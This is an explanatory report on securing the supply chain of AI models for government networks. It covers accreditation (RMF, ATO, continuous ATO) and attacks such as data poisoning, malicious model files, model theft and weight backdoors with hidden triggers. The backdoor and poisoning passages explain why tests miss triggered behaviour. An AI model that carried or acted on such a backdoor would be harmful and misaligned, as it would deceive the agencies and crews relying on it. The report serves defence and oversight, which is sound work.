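# Secure model supply chains for government AI: accreditation, poisoning and theft, operational data in training, and continuous delivery

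## How a model reaches a government network

A machine learning model is a program whose behavior comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. Large language models, which power chatbots, have billions of weights and learn from huge collections of text. Governments want to run such models on their own networks, some of which hold secrets. Many governments require a formal decision, generally called accreditation, that a system is secure enough before anyone may use it on those networks. In the United States, accreditation takes the form of an authority to operate (ATO), in which a senior official formally accepts the system's cybersecurity risk.

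To decide well, the official has to know where the model came from. The supply chain for ordinary software consists mostly of source code that relies on other source code. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of security problems that developers reported in AI projects, adds models, datasets and specialized development platforms to this, each with its own suppliers.

Two names in American documents can confuse new readers. The Department of Defense also calls itself the Department of War, a secondary title according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). On September 29, 2026, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The legal definitions remain the same for now, Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes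 confusion among federal agencies*, the new term takes its meaning from the section of US law that already defined artificial intelligence, and some agencies' websites still mix the two terms. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI and allied cyber agencies, relies on the same section of law, so its advice on "AI" applies unchanged to "Super Intelligence".

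In a hypothetical supply chain, a defense agency downloads an open-weight language model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run. The agency fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on 200,000 classified maintenance and patrol reports, so that mechanics can ask why a certain pump keeps failing and planners can ask what patrols saw on a certain road. It hosts the fine-tuned model on a cloud approved for secret information and retrains it every month on the newest reports.

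### From raw data to monthly updates

The possible attackers differ mainly in what they can access. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes outsiders with no legitimate access, insiders such as the people who label data, intermediaries who run model-sharing sites or maintain software libraries, and end users with valid accounts. All four types appear at some point on a model's route to a government network.

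The chain begins with raw text, much of it from the public web. The model's developer decides what to collect, but website owners decide what their pages contain and can change a page the day before a crawler copies it. An attacker may therefore be able to tamper with the training data without breaking into anything, by planting text where a crawler will find it. Developers often know little about what they have gathered. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites a Stanford Internet Observatory finding of 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Material planted with more care could also go unnoticed. Of the training data, the invented agency controls only its own reports. To tamper with those, an attacker would need someone among the crews who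 write them or a way into the reporting system.

Much of the data then needs labels, such as the correct answer to a question or a ranking of two answers by quality. People and automated systems share this work, and the company that trains the model often has no direct control over the workers or the labeling software. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes collecting and preparing data as a stage "particularly vulnerable to supply chain attacks" because it depends on outside sources, third-party tools and human annotators. A bribed annotator can mark wrong answers as right, and a few bad labels are hard to tell from honest mistakes. The agency's labelers would need security clearances, which makes them harder to recruit and leaves fewer people to check one another's work.

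Next comes the base model, the general-purpose model that the developer trains from all this material. The developer controls it until publication. After that, the operator of a hub such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, holds the files and passes them to users. Someone along this route can hide ordinary malicious code in the package that runs as soon as a user loads the model. Cesarano and Monperrus report that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that did this. To counter such attacks, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance that the NSA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre co-signed, recommends file formats that cannot carry executable code, and finds that they rarely have significant drawbacks. But no file format prevents a backdoor, in which an attacker leaves the package free of malicious code and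 changes the weights themselves so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a chosen trigger.

The agency takes control at the fine-tuning stage, when its staff choose the reports, write the sample questions and answers, and run the training. Whoever curates those samples can poison them. Many projects add an alignment round, in which people rank the model's answers to shape its tone and safety limits. Batzolis and colleagues treat alignment as a separate step because a different group could corrupt it through the rankings. Fine-tuning also makes the weights a more valuable target, because the agency starts with a file that anyone could download and ends with one from which a skilled thief might recover pieces of classified reports.

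Engineers often finish by rounding a model's weights to fewer digits so that it can run on smaller machines. Batzolis and colleagues point to work in which a model looked harmless at full precision but behaved differently after rounding. An agency that tests only the full-precision model may therefore miss problems in the rounded version it deploys.

All of these steps depend on software libraries, which companies and volunteers maintain. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running an AI system and found 4,664 declared direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies, the total came to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. The count covers an entire stack, from data collection to serving. The agency would probably install less than that, but its staff won't read even a hundredth of the code. One bad package can compromise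 a system. Early in 2026, attackers exploited a compromised dependency in the automated build process of LiteLLM, a library for connecting applications to language models, and published a release that stole cloud credentials and login keys from those who installed it.

Hardware is the part of the supply chain least specific to AI, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre considers most of its risks the same as in any data center. A few chip makers and the firms that build servers around their chips control it. AI adds specialized accelerator chips, which have their own drivers and firmware (the low-level software built into a device). An attacker who compromised that software would be operating beneath most of the agency's defenses and might be able to read the model's weights from memory. The usual precautions apply, such as accepting only signed drivers and checking a machine's software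 each time it starts.

The model then needs a host, which in the example is a cloud company. The company's administrators control the machines, while the agency controls the accounts. An intruder at the provider could copy the weights or read the questions that planners type, and a weakness in resources that several customers share could let one customer reach another. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that contracts can leave it unclear who is responsible for preventing each of these. End users also gain access to the model at this stage. A user with a valid account can try to get it to reveal a report he isn't authorized to read, and defenses against outsiders don't stop him.

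Updates come last and continue for as long as the model is in use. Library maintainers send patches, the base model's developer releases new versions, and the agency itself produces a new model every month. Batzolis and colleagues separate updates from first delivery because people trust them differently. Updates often install automatically, without human review, through a channel that everyone already considers safe. They can also change a model's behavior without any attacker. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4, which customers could use only through OpenAI's servers, fell from 84% to 51% accuracy at identifying prime numbers within three months, and customers had no older version to go back to. The agency has some protection from such changes because a downloaded file stays the same until someone replaces it, but its own retraining can still introduce them. If users rate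 the model's answers and the ratings go into next month's training data, a malicious user can slightly influence what the model learns. The NSA and its partners conclude that verification and validation are necessary each time new data or user feedback goes into a model, which for this agency means every month.

By the time the agency first handles the model, other people have made most of the important decisions about it. Batzolis and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they sorted the provisions of three major governance frameworks by the stage at which each applies. Requirements to produce evidence, such as logs and reports, cluster around deployment, when regulators can see the system, but decisions about data and capabilities are made much earlier, when regulators see the least. The study analyzed documents rather than how agencies work, but its findings broadly match the agency's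 position.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort harms by which of three properties an attack compromises. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read something. Integrity means nobody has altered it without permission. Availability means it works when its users need it.

Data poisoning, the alteration of training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants, is an attack on integrity. The NSA and its partners explain that models "learn their decision logic from data", so whoever can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. An attacker who alters a conventional program's database corrupts its records, but one who alters training data corrupts the program itself. For example, a poisoned maintenance model might recommend the usual part for every pump except one. Poisoning can also be an attack on availability, since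 an agency whose model has become useless has in effect lost it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre uses the term "availability poisoning" when the aim is merely to make a model perform badly.

Confidentiality covers two distinct losses, leakage of the training data and theft of the model. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an attacker can extract passages the model has memorized, infer whether a particular record was in the training set, or deduce general facts about the data from the model's answers. Querying the model can be enough for any of these. In model theft, the attacker takes the weights and can then run the model on their own machines, unmonitored and indefinitely. Theft makes leakage worse because it removes any limit on the number of queries.

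### Classification levels and air gaps

Governments grade secrets by the harm that disclosure would do. Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, set three American levels. Information is Confidential if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The order still governs, as ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) confirms; ISOO is the office that oversees the classification system. (Confidential, the lowest level, has little to do with confidentiality, the property.)

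Under the order, items that are each unclassified can become classified as a compilation if together they reveal an association that none reveals alone. A model trained on 200,000 reports is good at finding such associations. The NSA and its partners advise that an AI system's output should generally carry the same classification as its input, so the invented model's answers would be Secret if its reports are. This is a sensible default, but it may set the level too low when an answer draws on hundreds of reports to show, for example, which units have run short of spare parts.

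The level also determines where the model can run. The Pentagon grades cloud services by impact level, and level 6 covers information up to Secret. STIG Viewer's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2024) reproduces the rule that such information must be kept on dedicated cloud infrastructure in facilities approved for classified work. Missions above Secret follow other policies instead, according to the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025) from DISA, the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks. Commercial firms supply clouds at level 6. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes Azure Government Secret, which is operated by cleared US citizens and connects directly to SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information.

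People often call such networks air-gapped, sometimes loosely. Under the official US definition, reproduced in a CISA (2020) glossary, two systems are separated by an air gap only if they have no physical connection and data is moved between them by hand, under human control. A network that receives files through an automatic gateway does not qualify, however isolated it is otherwise. A true air gap keeps out attackers on the internet and makes it much harder to get stolen weights out. It does not protect against problems already in the model, such as a backdoor, which enter the network when someone brings the base model across. Security patches also have to be brought across by hand, so fixes tend to arrive late.

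### Why approving a model differs from approving code

Approval procedures developed around programs that people can read. A reviewer can inspect the source code, compare a new version with the old one line by line, scan for known flaws, and sometimes rebuild the program from source to check that the result matches what the vendor delivered. Few reviewers do all of this for every product, but their ability to do so is part of the basis for approval.

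Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and configuration files, from trained ones. A reader can tell from a symbolic artifact's content what it will do, but nobody can infer a trained artifact's behavior by inspecting its numbers. The agency could compare January's weights with February's and see that the numbers changed, without learning whether the model now gives worse advice on pumps. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, proves that the file is the one the developer published, but not that he trained it as he describes. Repeating the training would not settle the matter either, because two runs on the same data generally produce different weights.

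The remaining option is to test the model's behavior. Testing finds common faults quite well, but to find a backdoor the tester would have to happen to use its trigger, and a three-word trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 words could be any of 125 trillion sequences.

Still, most of an AI system consists of libraries, servers, accounts and logs rather than weights, and the old methods work on those. *COSAiS Use Cases*, from the US standards institute NIST, takes this position. It treats NIST's existing catalog of security requirements, SP 800-53, as a common foundation for AI. NIST is writing overlays, which are sets of adjustments to the catalog, for particular kinds of AI system. Whether adjustments are enough depends on how much of the danger lies in the weights.

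### Three views

*Pathway to AI Readiness*, a checklist from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, asks project teams to name the authorizing official who will decide on deployment. It also points them to the criteria for continuous authorization, under which an approval stays in force while the software changes. These two entries reflect different ideas of what an approval is for, and British defence has acted on a third.

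The oldest view is that an independent official should examine each system and accept its risk in writing before anyone uses it. Advocates of continuous authorization want the official to approve the process that builds, tests and monitors the software, so that each release from that process doesn't need a new signature. Secure by Design, which replaced accreditation in British defence, has no such approval and makes the system's owner responsible for its security for as long as it runs.

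## The case for approval by an independent official before use

Advocates of independent approval want someone who isn't responsible for the schedule to decide whether a security repair can wait. Suppose the agency's project leader has promised mechanics a working model by June 1. In late May an assessor discovers that anyone with the labelers' shared password can change training samples without leaving a trace. The repair would take three weeks. The project leader would have to answer for the delay, while a poisoned sample would harm crews in the field or other systems on the same network, perhaps years later. Even a careful leader could decide to postpone the repair under those conditions.

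American rules require this separation. According to *800-137*, a set of notes on the federal process, an authorizing official can't also own a system that he or she authorizes. The Department of Defense (DoD) instruction *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) requires each military service and defense agency to appoint an authorizing official for every system. Only government personnel, not contractors, can hold the role, and they need expertise in the system's technology. Their annual performance reviews take into account how well they manage cybersecurity risk. For nuclear command and control systems, the official is the head of US Strategic Command. The official is independent of the project but not of the agency, whose leaders make the appointment and usually want the project to succeed too.

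The official has to decide before anyone uses the system because some harms are permanent. An agency can take a faulty website offline and repair it, but it can't undo the theft of a model's weights, or of the classified reports a thief may recover from them. *Outpaced* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes American approvals as slow and duplicative, but it rejects a proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, to skip compliance work before authorization. It argues that if a system nobody assessed leaks sensitive data, no fine will undo the harm.

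Another reason for independent approval is that a reviewer can't check a data scientist's account of a model by reading its weights. The reviewer can only ask for more evidence, and unless someone outside the team can demand it, the people who built the model choose what to test.

### The seven steps

The American procedure for such a decision is the Risk Management Framework (RMF). NIST wrote it, and a White House budget office circular requires federal agencies to follow it, according to NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). DoD adopted it for defense systems through the 2022 instruction.

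The status of the Risk Management Framework (RMF) at the Pentagon has become slightly confusing. In September 2025 the Department of War announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct with five phases, from design to operations. It called the RMF the "previous" framework and criticized it for static checklists and manual work. But the new construct still includes authorizations to operate, and in August 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology still described the RMF as the framework that governs them.

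The **Prepare** step has the most tasks, eighteen in DoD's version. The agency assigns roles, decides how much risk it will tolerate and lists the kinds of information the system will hold. The authorizing official then draws the authorization boundary, which determines what her signature will cover. For the maintenance model, she might include the training machines, the servers that answer questions, the channel that carries new reports, and all the user accounts. The base model's developer is outside the boundary because the agency controls nothing there. The agency also identifies protections it can inherit. Its cloud company already guards the buildings and vets the administrators, so the project doesn't have to.

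**Categorize.** The system's owner rates how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do, and the official or her representative approves the ratings. Confidentiality would probably be high here, because the reports are Secret. Integrity might be moderate, if an experienced mechanic would notice most bad advice about pumps. Availability could be low as long as the paper manuals are on the shelf, but that rating may become too low, because people stop keeping manuals up to date once they have something easier to consult.

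In the **Select** step, the owner uses the ratings to choose a baseline of controls from NIST's catalog, SP 800-53. A control is a single security requirement, such as keeping a log of who used the system. The owner then adapts the baseline to the system. If the training machines have no wireless equipment, the owner can remove the wireless controls. If the team is worried about poisoning, it can add a control requiring two people to approve every change to the training samples. The official approves the plan before engineers build anything, so that disagreements can be settled in a meeting rather than by rebuilding the system.

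In the **Implement** step, engineers put the controls in place and record any departures from the plan. Here they encrypt the weights, log each question, and try to give every labeler a personal account. The labeling software allows only one account, so they record that the labelers will share it.

**Assess.** The official, rather than the project leader, chooses the assessor and decides how independent that person must be. The assessor checks that each control works. In the example, the assessor logs in as a labeler, changes forty answers, and finds no record of the changes in the logs. A scan finds a known flaw in the library that runs the accelerator chips. The team replaces the labeling software, which takes the three weeks the project leader had hoped to avoid. The team can't replace the library yet, because the corrected version doesn't work with the chips' drivers. That flaw goes into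 a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), a list of known weaknesses with the steps and dates for fixing them.

**Authorize.** The official receives the security plan, the assessment report and the POA&M. A representative may analyze the risk for her, but only she can decide. She can grant an ATO with or without conditions, allow testing only, or refuse. She has to judge whether the risk to the agency's operations and people, to other agencies and to the nation is acceptable, which is a broader range of risk than a project leader would normally consider. For the maintenance model, she might authorize use for one year on condition that the team replaces the library within 90 days.

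The **Monitor** step lasts until the agency retires the system. The owner tracks changes, assessors keep testing the controls, and the official revisits her decision as results come in. The agency's monthly retraining is part of this step, under separate rules on when a changed model needs a new approval.

### An ATO for the host, an assessment for the model

These steps apply to any computer system and don't specifically address weights or training data. DoD tried to fill that gap in July 2024 with its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*. A year later DoD (2025) issued a second version, and the most significant addition was a list of controls for assessing models. The guide is advice that DoD organizations can adjust, but they must still assess and authorize every system. The guide doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in operation, although DoD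 wants organizations to use it in their annual reviews.

DoD divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure layer, which consists of the computers, storage, networks and security monitoring around the model. The infrastructure layer has an authorization boundary and needs an ATO. The model doesn't need an ATO because DoD treats it as a component rather than a whole system. Under the 2022 instruction, anything below the level of a whole system, such as a piece of hardware or a software package, goes through a procedure called Assess Only, in which specialists assess the item but no official issues an ATO for it.

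For the maintenance model, the team would first work out which security requirements apply to the model itself and adapt the controls accordingly. It would then scan and test the model against them and collect the evidence. DoD asks for a record of where the agency acquired the model, its training background, and the results of scans and security tests. It also asks for a software bill of materials (a machine-readable list of the product's components), purchasing documents and a record of changes. The team adds all of this to the host system's authorization package. A security assessor reviews the combined package, and the official makes a single decision about the whole system, including the model.

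The arrangement makes practical sense because a file of weights can't open a network connection or read a database until a machine runs it, so most of the protections belong to the machine. If three bases run the same model, all three can use the same evidence. The arrangement also covers small devices. A tablet that mechanics carry to a broken vehicle may itself be only an assessed component, in which case the model's evidence goes into the same package as the tablet's. The machines on which the agency trains the model also need an authorization, because an intruder could poison the model there.

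The 2022 instruction offers some protection against a well-defended host making a doubtful model look acceptable. When officials plan, buy and test a system, DoD requires them to rate its risk by the most severe threat to any single component. If the model is the weakest part, it should set the rating for the whole system.

The quality of the evidence is a bigger problem. The agency can document its own fine-tuning completely, down to which clerk labeled which report. For the base model, it can record the download and its hash, and attach whatever the developer has published about the training. The package will therefore have the least evidence about the stages the agency didn't control. DoD acknowledges that there is "currently no one-size-fits-all answer" to which security criteria are sufficient, and advises teams to agree with the official on what each checkpoint must validate. Officials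 may therefore differ on whether to accept a developer's word about training data or return the package.

A newer rule extends this requirement for evidence to software that AI helped to write. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that since September 8, 2026, Pentagon software projects have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code. This record goes into the project's evidence package with the bill of materials, so if a chatbot wrote part of the maintenance system's login page, the official should be able to find out which chatbot it was.

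### From threats to controls

An appendix to the guide connects threats to controls by phase of a system's life. DoD took the threats from ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems that the nonprofit MITRE maintains, and sorted them into four phases. Each phase has its own list of controls, marked to show whether each one applies to the infrastructure, the model or both. DoD doesn't match individual controls to threats, so the last column below gives a selection of listed controls that bear directly on the threat beside them.

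| Phase | Threat | General advice | Relevant controls on the phase's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | An adversary gets in through compromised hardware, data, software or a compromised model | Set standards for suppliers and identify trustworthy ones | Provenance (SR-4) and tamper detection (SR-9) for the model; supplier reviews (SR-6) for both parts |
| Development | An intruder in the training environment adds or alters data, or changes the learning process | Control configurations and identities, use encryption, monitor training | Two-person approval of changes (CM-5(4)) for both parts; integrity checks (SI-7(1)) for the model |
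| Deployment | An attacker uses queries to infer what was in the training data | Control access, scan and monitor the running system | Filtering of outputs (SI-15) for both parts; planted data that exposes a theft (SI-20) for the model |
| Monitoring | An attacker floods the system with junk data | Build strong monitoring and protect it from misdirection | Continuous monitoring (CA-7) for both parts; incident monitoring (IR-5) for the model |

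At the maintenance agency, two-person approval would stop a single bribed labeler from changing the recommended part for a pump, and integrity checks would reveal whether someone had altered the file of samples overnight. Neither would help if the base model's developer had planted a backdoor before publication. The agency depends on the measures in the first row for that, which are mostly choosing suppliers well and checking that the model file is the one they published.

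The lists are also long. The development list has about 200 entries, and 33 of them are general engineering principles that DoD assigns to the model alone. One is "reduced complexity". An assessor can apply that to a login system, but it's hard to see what they would check in a model with billions of weights. DoD describes the appendix as a starting point and leaves teams to decide which controls are appropriate and feasible. That is probably unavoidable, but it means two packages can both follow the guide and offer quite different protection.

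DoD is more specific about flaws that remain. When a scan finds a high or critical flaw, administrators fix the infrastructure and data scientists then retest the model, because the fix can affect how the model performs. If the team can't fix the flaw before deployment, the official must either refuse authorization or justify the deployment in the POA&M and note the remaining risks. Systems that skipped RMF steps also need POA&M entries and can get only an ATO with conditions. An official may even accept a system that nobody monitors if she documents the reasons and obtains an exception to policy.

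For the flawed chip library, the entry might name the engineer responsible, set the 90-day deadline, and require the team to cut the training machines off from the rest of the network in the meantime. If an intruder gets in through the library on day 60, investigators will know who accepted the risk and why. This record is a large part of what independent approval offers, and a project leader working alone would have little reason to create it. However, it covers only flaws that someone has found. If no test has triggered a backdoor, the official accepts that risk unknowingly, with no entry or deadline for fixing it.

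### NIST's overlays for AI

A long list of controls is easier to use if someone explains what each one means for a model. NIST is trying to provide that explanation with its overlays. It began the project as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) and renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on October 20, 2026, to comply with the order on terminology.

An overlay can add, change or remove controls in a baseline. It can also set values that the catalog leaves open, such as how often to scan for flaws, and explain how a general requirement applies to a particular technology. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, by NIST's Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), describes how to write an overlay by choosing a use case, assessing its risks, selecting and adapting controls for them, and comparing the result with what an organization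 already has in place.

Pillitteri and Vassilev's example for model poisoning goes further than DoD's appendix because it ties controls to a single threat. It lists eleven controls, including least privilege (giving people only the access they need), change control, integrity checks and system monitoring. Only one, on supply chains, is specifically about what suppliers do. The others mainly protect the model while the organization has it. The example is preliminary, but it shares this weakness with DoD's lists.

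NIST plans an overview and four volumes of overlays, on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. So far there is only an early outline of the overview and the predictive AI volume, which NIST (2026) prepared for a January workshop. NIST intended to publish full drafts of both by June 2026, but in October its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed nothing newer than the outline. NIST aims to complete the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

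One of the outline's two use cases is close to the running example. In it, an organization uses sensor data to predict when equipment will fail, issues work orders automatically, and updates the model based on the repairs actually needed. But the maintenance agency uses a language model, so it will have to wait for the volume on generative AI.

The outline also suggests how much the overlays will change. Its summary table covers eleven sample controls. NIST plans to adapt the explanatory discussion for all eleven and to recommend specific values for one, on vulnerability scanning. It doesn't plan to alter the requirement itself for any of them. The discussion of least privilege, for example, extends the principle from users to models and automated pipelines. The agency's monthly retraining job would then have permission to read new reports but not to edit old ones. This would help an assessor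 who has applied least privilege for years but never seen a training pipeline, though it doesn't provide a new way to examine weights. NIST has asked reviewers whether the catalog needs entirely new controls, so the final overlays may go further.

The outline assumes that a system needs only a moderate level of protection and that the organization has already implemented the matching baseline. NIST says it will revisit this assumption. An agency with Secret reports would need to build on a stricter baseline.

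### Relying on other people's assessments

An authorizing official can't inspect every data center herself. For cloud services, federal agencies use the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which lets many agencies rely on one security assessment of a provider's service. This reuse, called reciprocity, often works less well than intended, but the maintenance agency could hardly do without it.

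The Pentagon builds its impact levels on FedRAMP. According to DoD, a service with a FedRAMP authorization automatically qualifies for level 2, which covers public information. For level 4, which covers unclassified information that is not public, the provider must also meet extra defense controls called FedRAMP+. Level 5, one step below the level for Secret, covers more sensitive unclassified information. DISA can assess a cloud service in general and issue a provisional authorization for it. The official at an organization that wants to use the service can rely on that authorization when she issues her own ATO, but she judges the organization's proposed use herself.

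The maintenance agency might therefore build a prototype at level 2 from published equipment manuals, but it would have to move to level 6 before loading any Secret reports. At either level, the cloud's authorization does not cover the model, which still has to go through Assess Only.

Outside assessors do much of this work in Australia. Under the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP), the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, endorses individual assessors, many of them from private firms. They compare a system with the government's Information Security Manual and report on its weaknesses, but they cannot approve it. An official in the agency that will use the system reads the report and decides whether to accept the risk. IRAP assessors can examine systems up to the Secret level, while the Directorate's own assessors handle Top Secret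 ones. IRAP assessors have some independence from the agency, but cloud companies that want government customers often commission and pay for the assessments, so an assessor may have a commercial reason to be lenient.

### Approving what one doesn't understand

This case assumes that the official's judgment is worth having. Critics can fairly object that the official signs for a model without being responsible for how well it works, and possibly without understanding it. DoD accepts the first point, stating that authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance". Separate testing programs and the teams that build and use the model have that responsibility.

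According to the guide, performance results should still inform the official's decision. If the package also shows how the team trained, tested and hardened the model, she can understand its capabilities and risks well enough to accept them, even if she couldn't build it herself. The guide is also meant to give officials a common vocabulary for AI and some familiarity with developers' tools, and the 2022 instruction makes technical expertise a factor in choosing these officials.

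This is a reasonable answer if the people who examine the evidence can interpret it, but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts that they can. It argues that assessment staff rarely combine deep knowledge of the newest commercial software, the threats to it, the mission and the RMF, and it calls the result "compliance theater". This judgment is based on policy documents and practitioners' experience, not a measured failure rate, but it's easy to believe of language models, which many assessors first encountered only a few years ago. The center proposes having AI systems attack the software continuously under human supervision, while still keeping an assessment before use.

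A second problem, which better training wouldn't fix, is that DoD assesses security and performance separately, while poisoning concerns both. If the maintenance model had a backdoor, the performance testers, who ask ordinary questions, would report high accuracy, and the security assessors, who scan for malicious code and known flaws, would report finding none. Both reports could be correct, and the official who relied on them would approve the model. To do better, she would have to insist at the planning stage that one of the teams search for hidden behavior, and be willing to delay the project until it had.

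## The case for approving the delivery process instead of each release

An assessment describes a system as it was when assessors examined it. Suppose the maintenance agency gets its one-year ATO in July. In August a library maintainer sends a patch, in September the programmers rewrite the login page, and every month the agency retrains the model. By spring the official's authorization covers a version of the system no assessor has examined. Advocates of continuous authorization argue that she then knows little about the risk she has accepted.

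Seeking authorization can also leave a system less secure for a while. ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook*, written by officials and vendors, reports that teams often freeze updates and patches during an assessment, except for critical flaws, so that the paperwork stays accurate. A first authorization can take from 6 to 36 months, so a team may leave known flaws unpatched for a long time.

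The proposed remedy is to approve what stays the same while the software changes: the team, the monitoring and the pipeline, a chain of automated tools that turns a programmer's change into running software and blocks it if it fails a check. MeriTalk reports that George Lamb, a Pentagon software official, described a traditional ATO as a "checkbox" and said a continuous one can demonstrate security at any moment. Advocates also think that frequent releases are safer in themselves. Rise8's *cATO Playbook* presents continuous delivery as a way to reduce risk, partly because a team that can release at any time can repair a flaw quickly. A reviewer will also understand a 20-line change better than a year's worth of changes at once.

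### Kessel Run and its forerunners

The idea grew out of shared hosting platforms. 18F, a technology team in the General Services Administration, sped up approvals for applications on its platform, cloud.gov. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, offered an "ATO-in-a-day" on its own platform. Applications on both inherited most of their controls from the platform, so assessors could focus on what each application added.

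Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, took this further. On April 18, 2018, authorizing official Lauren Knausenberger signed a memorandum titled "Implementation of Ongoing Authorization for Agile Software Development". According to Rise8's *The Evolution of Continuous Authority to Operate*, this was the first continuous authorization to operate (cATO). The first two applications, Raven and Marauder, ran on the military's secret network, and the unit could release updates within hours. It could also produce a complete, current authorization package for every release, so Knausenberger could see how each one met the controls without the unit having to wait for her signature.

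Bryon Kroger, who led the Kessel Run team and coined the term cATO, later founded Rise8, so the firm has an interest in how people remember this history. Even so, it is critical of what came next. It says senior leaders began "certifying the people and the process" instead of the systems, and some organizations were allowed to release software without doing the assessment work. Rise8 calls this "Shadow ATO". If the complaint is fair, the term cATO has covered two different practices. A pipeline that assesses every release is much easier to defend than a decision to trust a good team.

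### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense (2022) admitted in *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* that it had focused on obtaining authorizations and fallen short on monitoring afterwards. It required an authorizing official to demonstrate three competencies before a system could move to a cATO.

Continuous monitoring feeds data from every control to a dashboard, as close to real time as possible, and people check the controls that tools can't. Active cyber defense means responding to an attack while it is happening, and the department does not consider scanning and patching alone sufficient. A secure software supply chain requires the team to build on a platform that follows an approved design and can produce a bill of materials.

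The official and her organization's security chief must take the case for a cATO to the Pentagon's chief information security officer, who decides whether to grant it. The approval has no expiry date, and the original ATO stays in effect.

The Department of Defense's 2024 *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* sorts the evidence under platform, processes and people. (DevSecOps means that development, security and operations staff work as one team.) An applicant must already have an ATO, with no findings rated high or very high. A qualified outside party must try to break into both the development and live environments within 90 days, and then every year. Staff must rehearse their response to a failed check or an intrusion, and the applicant must have an active group, led by senior managers, that watches for insider threats.

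These demands suit two kinds of project. In the simpler kind, software runs on the platform where the team builds it. In the other, the team delivers it to a system with a separate ATO. The Forge, for example, builds software for Navy ships that each have their own authorization, so the two sides need agreements on sending software to the ships and results back to The Forge.

Few teams met the standard at first. In October 2024, the Pentagon's chief information security officer, David McKeown, said the department had three good candidates but hadn't yet awarded a cATO, according to MeriTalk. He evidently wasn't counting Kessel Run's. The Army set out its own route that December. *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) gives criteria for moving systems over, and *Army Development, Security, and Operations Pipeline Certification* (2024) gives a procedure for certifying pipelines.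 AFCEA, a defense industry association, reports that the first two systems to take this route were Nett Warrior, a handheld device for soldiers, and Gabriel Nimbus.

By April 2026 the Army had four approved platforms. Leo Garciga, then its chief information officer, described the most successful one in Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026). It grew from two simultaneous development efforts to 23, and its latest delivery took about a week instead of the usual 30 to 45 days. Another platform sends out code for cyber defense every day with little human review. However, Garciga chose his best case, and these figures measure speed rather than security.

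A cATO also can't shorten a project's first authorization, because the applicant must already have one. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology concludes that reformers have left the first half of the military approval process almost untouched.

### One change through the pipeline

Suppose the maintenance agency has a cATO and a programmer writes 200 lines of code for a button that lets mechanics report a bad answer. A second programmer reviews the code, because the agency doesn't let anyone approve their own work. The pipeline then builds the program on its own servers and exports a bill of materials. It sets up those servers from configuration files, so the test machines match the live ones.

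Next the pipeline scans the code for dangerous patterns and compares the bill of materials with a public catalog of known flaws. It finds a critical flaw in the agency's version of the web-form library that the button uses. The release stops at a control gate, a check it must pass to continue, until the programmer installs the corrected version.

A different tool attacks a running copy of the program. It enters a database command in the new comment box, the program carries out the command, and the pipeline blocks the release a second time. After the programmer fixes the flaw, the pipeline signs the release so that the live servers can recognize it, stores it in an approved repository, and installs it that afternoon. The authorizing official doesn't sign anything, but she can see the release, the two failures and the repairs on her dashboard.

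The agency's cybersecurity provider watches the program from then on. If one copy starts sending data to an unfamiliar address, the platform can shut that copy down automatically. Three weeks later, researchers announce a flaw in a second library. The team searches its archived bills of materials, finds every release that contains the library, and sends out a patch the next day.

Suppose instead that the team ignores the announcement and ten more like it. Once open flaws exceed the limit the team agreed to, the provider or an assessor can start a review, and the Pentagon's chief information security officer may revoke the cATO. If the previous authorizing official agrees, the system returns to its original ATO. Mechanics can still use their button, but the team must use the traditional process for later changes. A team used to releasing every afternoon has a good reason to patch on time to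 avoid this.

### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

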